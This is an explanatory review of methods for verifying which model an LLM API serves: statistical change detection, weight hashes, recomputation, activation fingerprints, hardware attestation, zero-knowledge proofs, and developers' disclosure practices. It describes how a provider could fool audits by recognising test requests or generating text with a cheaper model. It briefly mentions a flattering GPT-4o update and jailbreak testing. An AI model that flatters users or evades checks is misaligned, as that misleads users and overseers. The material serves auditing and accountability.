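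The coarse number formats that models run in make exact ties between tokens common, when they would otherwise almost never occur. Small variations on the server then determine which of the tied tokens is returned. To find border inputs, the tester sends thousands of one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then sends each of these 50 times to record how often each answer appears. A routine check sends five border inputs three times each.

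In its simplest form, the test reports a change if a new token appears or an old one is missing. This rule suits large samples, but with three requests, a prompt with two equally likely answers will give the same answer every time in a quarter of checks, so the other will appear to be missing even if nothing has changed. The researchers therefore measured how much the frequencies had changed and averaged this over the five prompts.

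On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to run at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at a similar price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT costs more than logprob tracking but is nearly as accurate.

The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. They searched only cheap endpoints, so the figure may not hold for flagship models. An earlier search that included a few better-known models found 59 border inputs for GPT-4o on OpenAI's API and 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's, but none for the same Claude model on Amazon Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests. Models that reason before they answer are harder to test, because the first token may be part of hidden reasoning. Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so the tester may have to search again after a confirmed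 change.

In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports that many endpoints behave differently at temperature zero than at temperatures just above it, although their behavior should be almost the same. This remains unexplained, but the most likely reason is that some providers run special code when the temperature is exactly zero, as Anthropic did with its workaround of December 2024. If so, a monitor that uses temperature zero may be testing code that doesn't handle most customers' requests.

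### What continuous monitoring found

Frequent checks can produce many false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated every hour, would raise about 438 a year for an endpoint that never changed. Leshin and colleagues therefore add up the evidence over successive checks and declare a change only when the total passes a threshold. In their trials, this method detected a new model, a quantised version and new serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

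In the logprob study, Chauvin and colleagues used a very strict threshold instead. They sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints in 2025 and compared each endpoint's latest 24 replies with the previous 24. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. Endpoint-years in the table are the total monitoring time across all of a provider's endpoints.

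| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
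| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

Models with published weights accounted for 34 of the 37 suspected changes. Anyone can check the weights, but each host chooses its own hardware, number format and software. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate events is slightly lower.

The monitoring found no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year. The threshold also limits which changes are reported. When *S* is 1.0, the probabilities of the tracked tokens have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The change in the three-token example above, with an *S* of 0.093, would have gone unreported. The monitoring therefore shows that OpenAI made no large change to those endpoints that affected the reply to "x", but it doesn't rule out smaller changes. Microsoft's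 Azure service had a suspected change on GPT-4o during the same months, so the choice of host can matter for closed models too.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about the earlier ones. Fireworks and xAI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. OpenAI's API returns a code meant to identify the configuration behind each answer, but Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, found this code too unstable to serve as a reference, even for dated snapshots.

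In a live trial of B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and counted a change only if the answers stayed different for at least four days. They found eight changes. The only confirmed one was on Together AI's endpoint for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Together's public changelog shows that on January 29, 2026 the company redirected requests for that model to a newer one with 14 billion parameters. Together had announced the change, but customers who didn't read the changelog would have kept getting answers under the old name. The researchers suggest that two other changes, on different hosts of a DeepSeek model, may be related to a similar redirect at Together, but this is a guess, since those hosts are separate companies.

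### What the tests leave open

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change, and only the provider can supply the evidence needed to attribute one to the weights. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected a change on an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Without that reply, the same data could have been mistaken for evidence of new weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with the same limitation. It asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number, and compares how often the model gives each answer. With 250 requests, which cost $0.003 to $0.048 for the four models priced, the test could usually tell 16 models apart, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. But it could also flag a model as different when only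 the settings had changed.

The size of a statistical difference is also a poor guide to its practical importance, which matters to anyone deciding whether to repeat a test. One of the suspected changes on Chutes altered how tokens appeared as text but not their probabilities. In the 2024 audit, differences in MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between two endpoints' scores on programming problems.

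Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models in *Ventor-QTest*. An endpoint's average deviation from a trusted reference was barely related to its score on GPQA Diamond. But endpoints with occasional extreme deviations did worse on Terminal-Bench as tasks involved more of the model's output. A plausible reason is that one bad stretch of output can ruin a task with many steps, while a short question is likely to miss such stretches. Seven endpoints are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that anyone who runs agents should look at the worst samples as well as the average.

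Few APIs return the logprobs that the cheapest method needs, and providers can change which requests they accept. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, so the method's one-token requests stopped working for those models.

Some changes don't affect the first token of a reply to "x". A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which would show only at the end of a reply. Classifiers and fallbacks take effect only for certain requests, so a monitor that checks only the first token would have missed the hidden limits on AI development work in Claude Fable 5. It would also have missed the Claude Code bug that erased earlier reasoning, because that bug was in the harness. Testers can cover more of the service with prompts closer to their own use. *AgentProv* (2026), for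 instance, applies an MMD test to a model's choice among several tools. But longer and more varied prompts cost more, and the one-token methods were meant to keep costs down.

Finally, a provider could recognise monitoring requests and treat them differently from ordinary ones, and a test based only on the answers cannot rule this out.

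## Ways to prove which model produced an answer

Most APIs return a model name with each answer. The provider's software writes that name, so it is only the provider's claim about which model ran. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users today cannot check whether an answer came from the advertised model.

Some APIs also return a code for the configuration behind each answer. An honest provider could use a stable code to tell customers about changes for free, but OpenAI's code has proved too erratic even for dated snapshots. A provider could also return any code it liked. Signing the answer would show who issued it, which could help in a dispute. But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that a signed receipt still comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

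Cai and colleagues examined how well outsiders can identify a model without the provider's help. They compared statistical tests on answers, benchmark scores, questions about the model's identity, and logprobs. They also considered how a provider might defeat an audit. It could quantise the model, send only some requests to a cheaper one, recognise test questions and answer those with the real model, or withhold information. Text-only methods often missed quantisation and partial substitution, and collecting more answers doesn't help if the provider recognises the audit. Logprobs gave stronger evidence, but few APIs return them, and firmer proof requires evidence from inside the service.

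### What a hash of the weights proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash, typically 256 bits long. Changing one weight in a model file gives a completely different hash, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to construct two files with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of a snapshot, anyone who later receives a copy can confirm that it is identical to the original.

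Publishing hashes of model weights would settle some of the confusion over safety tests. If the two government institutes had published a hash of the o1 weights they tested, and OpenAI had published a hash of the weights it released, readers could have checked whether the two matched. Readers would still have relied on OpenAI to report its hash truthfully.

A published hash of a weights file does not prove that a server loaded the file or used it to produce a particular answer. It also doesn't cover the system prompt, the filters or the sampling code. One hash may not even be enough for the weights. Willison quotes Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown as saying that the company serves Claude on four families of chips. If a provider converts the weights to a different number format for each family, each converted file has its own hash, and someone has to check that all the files derive from the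 same snapshot.

### Recomputing the answer

An auditor who holds the model's weights can check an answer by rerunning the request. Because of rounding, even an answer from the claimed model may not match exactly, so *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the answer departs from the auditor's calculation.

Their main method requires the provider and the auditor to use the same seed, so that both add the same random noise to the token scores. The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's complete answer through the weights, adds the noise, and works out which token should have won at each position. If the provider returned token *a* and the auditor's calculation favours token *b*, the discrepancy is

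$$\delta = (z_b + T g_b) - (z_a + T g_a)$$

where *z* is a raw score, *g* the noise and *T* the temperature. When the tokens agree, *δ* is zero. If the auditor's totals for *b* and *a* are 5.50 and 5.49, rounding could easily explain the provider's choice. If they are 5.50 and 4.20, it probably can't.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues averaged the discrepancies over 300 tokens and could distinguish a 4-bit quantised model from the original almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999). A shared seed leaves the provider almost no choice of words, whereas Gao and colleagues' test of answer distributions has to accept any plausible answer.

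The auditor has to measure the tolerance by first running the approved configuration on trusted hardware and recording how large the discrepancies get. If several configurations are acceptable, the auditor pools their results and flags only providers that fall outside the combined range. Each added configuration can widen that range and let a dishonest provider deviate further without being flagged. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method struggled to detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 when the pool covered two types of GPU, but did much better when the auditor and provider used the same type. A provider with four families of chips would therefore have to record which one handled each request, or accept a much looser test.

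Deterministic serving would remove the need for a tolerance. If the provider and the auditor used batch-invariant kernels and the same hardware and software, the auditor could run the request once and require every token to match.

Recomputation requires almost nothing from the provider beyond keeping records. The auditor needs less compute than it took to generate the answer, because a GPU can process the tokens of a finished text in parallel, often with three to five times the throughput of generating them. Random spot checks reduce the auditor's work further.

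The method's main limitation is that the auditor needs the weights, the seed and the whole input, including any hidden system prompt. Customers can already check hosts of published weights by sending their own requests at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Only someone with confidential access could check a closed model this way. The provider also must not choose the seed freely, or it could try many seeds and keep the answer it preferred.

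### Fingerprints of the activations

An auditor can learn more from each token if the provider also saves a small sample of the model's activations. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, do this in three steps:

1. For every 32 new tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Large numbers are less sensitive to the order of addition than small ones. At the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers, 99.5% of the exponents of these activations (the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale) matched exactly on recomputation.
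2. The provider encodes their positions and values as a polynomial with 128 coefficients of two bytes each. With one more number needed for decoding, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes. Storing all the last layer's activations for 32 tokens of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take 262,000.
3. The auditor runs the text through a trusted copy of the weights and compares the results with the fingerprint. In the usual 16-bit format, the check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

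In tests on three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, the method identified changes of model, prompt and numerical precision without error, even when the two sides used different GPUs. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that a single threshold for all models misses subtler changes, such as quantisation. Their fingerprint, which compresses the activations by random projection, detected 4-bit quantisation from only two tokens.

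Karvonen and colleagues describe a more basic weakness of both kinds of fingerprint. A fingerprint shows that the weights produce certain activations when given a text, but not that the weights generated the text. A host could have a small model write the answer, pass the finished text once through the large model and save a valid fingerprint. Auditing takes little compute because the model processes the finished text in parallel, and this kind of cheating would take little compute for the same reason.

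A fingerprint therefore needs a separate check on how the provider chose the tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used both while training a reasoning model on computers belonging to many untrusted contributors. Validators could check work up to 100 times faster than contributors produced it. They could also check only a random sample, because contributors did not know which batches would be checked and lost rewards if a batch failed.

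The auditor still needs the weights and usually a GPU. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for which the auditor needs no GPU, and reports that the scheme adds 0.97% to the provider's running time on a Llama 2 model.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation relies on evidence from a chip, so nobody has to repeat the calculation. As a protected machine starts, it hashes each piece of software it loads. The hardware uses a built-in key to sign these hashes together with a fresh random number from the checker, which prevents the operator from reusing old evidence. The checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones. To link this evidence to a particular answer, the approved program must also hash the weights as it loads them and sign each request and answer with a key that never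 leaves the protected machine.

Attestation takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof because the model runs in its ordinary number format. It can also cover the system prompt, filters and sampling code, as long as they run inside the protected machine.

A matching hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. If the approved software adds a hidden instruction to some requests, the attestation will still be valid. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes the usual solution, a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. An auditor could then inspect the code in private, compile it and compare its hash with the one the chip signed.

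The checker must trust the chip manufacturer's keys, firmware and physical protections. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA says its H100 protection is not meant to resist "sophisticated physical attacks". This matters more for proving model identity than for many other uses, because the suspected party may own the building and have unlimited time with the machine.

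Large companies already use attestation, mainly to protect data. According to noze, Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after comparing the server's attestation with "internal reference values". An outsider without those values could not repeat the comparison. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in which a key server releases decryption keys only to machines that pass such a check. They called it a sketch, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the research as a way to secure model weights and users' data. Customers could use the same method to verify which weights produced their answers, but no major developer yet offers this kind of outside verification.

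A provider that uses several kinds of chip would need attestation on all of them, or customers would have to know which answers it covered. Song objects that attestation works only with certain GPUs, and not with Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. That objection looks too broad, since Google's system includes a protected TPU platform.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs such as the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights as a hash does. For each answer, it then produces a proof that anyone can check against the commitment, the request and the answer. The checker doesn't need the weights and doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer, only the mathematics and the checking software.

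A simpler problem shows how checking can be cheaper than calculating. Suppose that a provider claims the product of two large matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. The checker picks a random list of numbers *r* and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, which is far less work than multiplying two matrices. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes the test with probability at most 1/*p*. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a 31-bit prime, which makes that probability about one in two billion. Proofs of inference extend this idea to the whole model. The provider commits to the intermediate results, then shows that the equations linking them hold for random challenges it could not have predicted. *Sable* draws these challenges from larger sets of numbers, which reduces the chance that a false proof succeeds to about 2<sup>−103</sup>.

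These proofs used to be far too slow. In 2024, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to prove one pass through it. A provider needs to commit to the weights only once, and a single proof can cover many tokens, so Ong and colleagues overestimated the time when they multiplied both figures by 2,000 and concluded that proving a 2,000-token answer would take weeks. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a new measurement of zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, where a proof for 1,024 tokens took 33.6 seconds, 341 times as long as running the model normally. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which adapts such proofs to training, reports about 131 seconds for 512 tokens at 13 billion parameters.

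In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Solberg's system has an overhead of 41 to 50 times, though against a different baseline. The table compares both systems with Song's.

| System | Largest model with full results | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights |
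|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters (16.15 billion used per token) | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 texts | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | One sampled proof in 450 seconds | 8 MB | Intended, but the security argument for this version is unfinished |

With an overhead of 40 to 95 times, proving every answer would be too expensive for a provider, but proving the answers to a test is manageable. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that price, proving one answer to each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond would cost about $13 and take five hours on one GPU, if every answer fitted within 4,096 tokens. But if the provider knew beforehand which answers it would have to prove, it could use the committed model for those and a cheaper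 one for the rest. To prevent this, the provider would have to be ready to prove any past answer on request.

A harder problem is that FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a modified model. To avoid rounding differences, both systems replace the original with a version that uses only whole numbers and has exactly one correct result. Sable's version agreed with the original on the most probable next token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, against 83.2% for the original. If a laboratory tested the original, the score wouldn't strictly apply to the model in the proof. The provider would need to serve the whole-number version to customers and have it evaluated separately.

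Proofs also differ in how much of the answer they cover. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the most probable one after a given text. Solberg, who built a competing system, says FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that a reply cut short passes as a complete one. A Sable proof covers every token, the sampling and the stopping rule.

Song tries to avoid the whole-number version. The provider runs its ordinary software, records the intermediate results, and proves that a random sample of them falls within the expected rounding error. The commitment covers the weights, hidden prompts, number formats and sampling rule. If half of the computation were wrong, ten random samples would miss it about once in 1,000. Song uses 105 samples from each of three groups because a dishonest provider could secretly retry a vast number of times. But under the default settings, a provider could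 still skip just under half of the computation and pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

Other researchers have used sampling to greatly reduce the computation that proofs need. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the activations, then reveals only those on a few paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, against 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof in the same comparison. However, the proof was larger, at 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and each check is more likely to miss a deviation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs of whole layers to a 70-billion-parameter model. Its authors work for a company that plans to deploy the method, and Song notes that their prototype doesn't hide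 the weights. The start-up Attestable announced fast proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model in August 2026, but noze found no public software that outsiders could use to repeat the measurements.

A full proof could expose some changes that a hash of the weights cannot. Steering vectors, one of the possible hidden limits on Fable 5, alter the activations, so the proof's equations would no longer hold. The proof would detect a changed system prompt only if the commitment included the prompt. Separate filters and fallback models need their own commitments and proofs. For agents, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing proofs cover only the model's computation, so a provider could still invent the results of a tool that it runs itself.

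### Checking secret weights

Developers can give auditors firm evidence about a model without publishing its weights. A hash is too short to reconstruct a model from, so an auditor can hold or even publish it at little risk. Proofs need more care. Solberg estimates that Sable would leak a closed model's weights after about 19,000 proofs, so it is suitable only for models with published weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but each of its commitments can serve at most 688,127 batches.

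To recompute answers, an auditor could keep a copy of the model, encrypted so that it can be opened only if both the developer and the auditor consent, or run the tests on the developer's premises. The auditor should check the copy when it is deposited by recomputing some of the live service's answers, since the developer could otherwise deposit the wrong file. Each extra copy could also be stolen, which may justify keeping it inside secure hardware.

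Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare such arrangements with the confidential access that companies already give financial auditors. They define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so for now even a well-run audit depends partly on what the company tells the auditor. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and recommend that findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. A hash would make it easy to state one such assumption, that the model has not changed.

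Sealed copies of the weights and serving software could also let an auditor ask new questions of a snapshot that the public service has retired, such as GPT-4 from March 2023.

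## What developers disclose about versions and changes

Customers and most testers have neither cryptographic proofs nor an auditor's access, so they depend on what developers publish about their models. In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders can use these publications to connect a safety result to the model that now answers requests. They call this connection a chain of custody, and they found no complete one at any of the nine developers they studied.

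### How the scorecard works

The nine developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Each ran a public API, had published some safety documentation and plausibly fell under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts, including Amazon Bedrock, Groq and Together AI, on four separate questions.

The developers' scorecard has 29 questions about version names, change logs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, links between safety tests and released versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. Most answers earn 0 or 1 point, but numerical ones, such as days of notice, earn up to 3. The maximum is 37 points, or 35 for a developer without a comparable chatbot.

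One person scored the developers using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, date and quotation for each score. A co-author then checked whether this evidence justified the scores, but did not score the developers independently. When all nine developers got zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

A safety report gets credit for identifying the tested model only if it gives an exact, unchanging identifier that customers can use in the API. "GPT-5" is the name of a product line, so it doesn't count.

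| Developer | Total score | Share of maximum | Safety-test questions met (of 7) | Names the tested snapshot | Terms allow benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% | 4 | No | No |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% | 3 | No | No |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% | 5 | Partly | No |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% | 4 | No | No |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% | 4 | No | No |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% | 0 | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% | 0 | No | Yes |
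| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% | 2 | No | Yes |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% | 4 | No | Yes |

The total score is a poor guide to whether a safety test can be traced to a model. A developer can earn nine points for long notice periods and long-lived models, but only seven for safety tests. Mistral and DeepSeek tied with xAI without meeting any of the seven safety-test criteria. Meta came last overall but met as many of these criteria as OpenAI did. Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list during the study, which may have lowered its score on other criteria.

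### Names, change logs and policies

Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, so a lack of testing does not explain the missing link between results and API versions. OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but does not explain which of them apply to gpt-5-2025-08-07, the model offered in the API. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) keeps this style of naming, with gpt-5.2-instant and gpt-5.2-thinking.

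Only Anthropic got credit for naming the tested snapshot, which was of Claude Opus 4.7. Abraham and Bucknall call the credit partial because some of the dangerous-capability scores came from other internal snapshots.

Eight developers keep a public change log, mostly for new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in how an existing version behaves. Two point out changes that affect safety, and two offer the log in machine-readable form.

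Anthropic's *Release Notes* from 2025 are typical. Anthropic announced higher rate limits for Sonnet 4's long context window on August 26, a PHP toolkit on August 27, and a new code execution tool on September 2. The notes have no entry for the August 29 load-balancing change that made the routing fault worse. Anthropic didn't yet know the change was harmful, so it couldn't have warned anyone, but a dated entry reading "load balancing changed" would have given customers something to compare with their own complaints.

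None of the seven developers with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot runs. Only Mistral got credit for including chatbot updates in its API change log. This seems a little harsh on OpenAI, because its API change log recorded in early 2026 that an alias had moved to the model ChatGPT was using at the time.

No developer ties its content policy to a model version. OpenAI's policy, for example, covers its whole service, so a reader of the GPT-5 card can't tell which revision applied to the tested model. This seems the least serious of the gaps, because a single policy is simpler for users and a dated archive of revisions would show which one applied.

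All nine also got zero for letting an outsider connect an API response to the matching safety evaluation, but Abraham and Bucknall apply two standards. In their table of definitions, they require only a match based on public information, which a developer could make possible by publishing a list of snapshots and their test results. In the discussion, they also expect outsiders to be able to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers are the ones that were tested, which requires technical proof that no major developer yet offers. The zeros therefore reflect both an easily fixed omission and a problem that is still hard to solve.

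Among the hosts, only Together AI publishes the number format of each model it serves. It lists OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as MXFP4, a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the format. Replicate identifies every deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall write that a tester who records the hash can later verify that the served version is identical to the one tested. A hash alone can't prove that, but it identifies a version much more precisely than a model name does.

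### What the scorecard can't detect

A survey of public documents can't detect practices that developers don't disclose. A developer may keep a perfect internal record of every snapshot, prompt and test and still score zero. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and warn against reading a low score as evidence of misconduct. A developer can also earn points for a promise it doesn't keep. One question requires only that the API return a version identifier or configuration code, so even a code as unstable as OpenAI's could qualify.

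Despite its title, the study doesn't count silent updates, and it defines them in two ways. In the main text, an update is not silent if the provider publishes documentation, a version number or a new evaluation. The table of definitions requires a disclosure that links the change to a named version and a date. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was not silent under the first definition but probably was under the second, because OpenAI's announcement gave a date but no snapshot name.

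Of the six developers found to restrict benchmarking, only Cohere explicitly mentions it in its terms. The other five prohibit customers from using the service to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that such clauses could extend to benchmarking. Their example is Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, where press reports gave benchmarking as one of the concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor. The clauses may discourage some testers, but independent groups such as Epoch AI and Vals AI regularly publish scores for these companies' models.

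Disclosure practices have also changed since the spring of 2026, when Abraham and Bucknall consulted many of their sources. OpenAI now publishes separate safety documents for some updates to models it has already released. One is *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated October 7. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists another for a further update to Luna on October 29.

### STREAM's rule on model versions

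In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. The standard covers benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons, but they think it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields. They use it to grade how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was.

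To meet the minimum on model versions, a developer must do the following:

1. State which versions of the model each test used.
2. Specify whether any of them was identical to the deployed version, and label it.
3. State whether each version had the full set of safeguards or a reduced set.

A developer also earns full credit if the deployed version was among those it tested. If it tested only earlier or alternative versions, it must estimate how their capabilities differ from the deployed model's to earn full credit.

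There is no established way to make this estimate, so McCaslin and colleagues accept any reasonable method. A developer could run both versions on a benchmark that can still distinguish them. If the early version scored 52% and the released one 55%, readers could judge whether the released model was still comfortably below a danger threshold of 60%. The developer could instead describe how much more training the released model had and its probable effect. Even a brief verbal description is acceptable, so OpenAI's remark that o3-mini had received only small improvements since its near-final checkpoint would apparently qualify. This standard is generous, because readers can't check such a remark or compare it with a threshold.

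The standard's sample text gives a timestamp for each tested version of an imaginary model, Apex 2.7, and states that one version was identical to the public release. A report in this form could get full credit and still fail Abraham and Bucknall's test, because customers can't request a model by its timestamp. A developer would satisfy both the standard and the test by adding the API name. The rule also covers only the model at release, so it doesn't help readers learn what has changed since.

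### The GPT-6 Astra system card as an example

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It lists the versions that SecureBio tested for biology, which partly satisfies the first part of the rule, but calling one of them a "pre-release" checkpoint doesn't satisfy the second. A sentence such as "This checkpoint is identical to the model released on September 3 as gpt-6-astra" would be enough. If the checkpoint was not identical, OpenAI would need to compare the two versions to earn full credit.

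OpenAI is clearer about safeguards. It ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, and its tests for users under 18 with the protections for teenagers switched on. It ran its jailbreak tests, which look for prompts that defeat a model's refusals, without the classifiers that protect the public service. These details are the kind of information that the third part requires, although the tests are not biology benchmarks.

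SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a fuller history of a later model. SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered its first findings on October 30, received updated configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. With the biology classifiers off, the first version refused 2.1% of requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders, and the updated version refused all of them.

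SecureBio says all its variants have "the same underlying model checkpoint". But the model's own refusals changed completely between the two versions, so either OpenAI had changed the model's instructions or the phrase refers to a common starting point for different final weights, and readers can't tell which. A version label should therefore identify the system prompt and any later training as well as the checkpoint.

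Developers also revise system cards after publishing them. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on the health benchmark HealthBench because it had misconfigured the original test. It also noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Citations of the card should therefore include the edition's date. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections of its card. Because the two have different safeguards, the wrong name could change how readers interpret a result.

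### Proposals for changes after release

Rules that require developers to disclose "material" or "substantial" changes rarely define these words in terms of a model's behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure instead.

- **Capability trigger.** If a change moves benchmark scores or refusal rates beyond a set threshold, or introduces a new dangerous capability, the provider repeats the full evaluation.
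- **Drift trigger.** If answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a set amount, the provider updates its documentation.
- **Component trigger.** If the provider changes a system prompt, classifier, router, tool or similar component, it records the change in a log within a fixed period.

They leave the thresholds and the reporting period undecided. They also recommend legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith and for non-commercial purposes, and who notify the provider.

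The component trigger would probably help most, because the provider doesn't have to judge beforehand whether a change matters. It would have covered the word limits in Claude Code, which Anthropic had thought harmless. The capability trigger is harder to apply because a provider can't know whether a change crosses the threshold until it has run the tests, so it needs a quick preliminary test for every change. The provider could also train its models to do well on the fixed tests while their behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving approved outsiders secret ones, but don't expect this to solve the problem entirely.

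Brundage and colleagues propose that companies report changes to an auditor, preferably in advance. The auditor's certificate would specify the model version, safety configuration and means of access it covers, and which changes require a new review. If such a change occurred, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until the review was complete. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the API's behaviour and configuration continuously.

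An auditor could learn of a sensitive change without the public hearing about it. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed threshold for which changes matter, comparable to materiality in financial accounts, and they warn auditors not to overreact to small changes. A company that reports only changes it considers important would probably have left out the load-balancing change of August 2025. Continuous monitoring is meant to catch such changes.

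### Why developers say less, and possible answers

Security is one reason not to disclose changes, because attackers can use a detailed notice about a repaired safeguard to look for similar weaknesses. But this justifies delaying the details more than withholding them permanently. Makers of installed software have to announce a repair so that customers will install it, whereas the operator of a hosted model can update everyone first and publish afterwards. SecureBio reported missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra to OpenAI on October 30 and published its findings on December 2, after OpenAI had fixed the problem. A provider could likewise log "safeguard changed" on the day of the change and add the details a month later.

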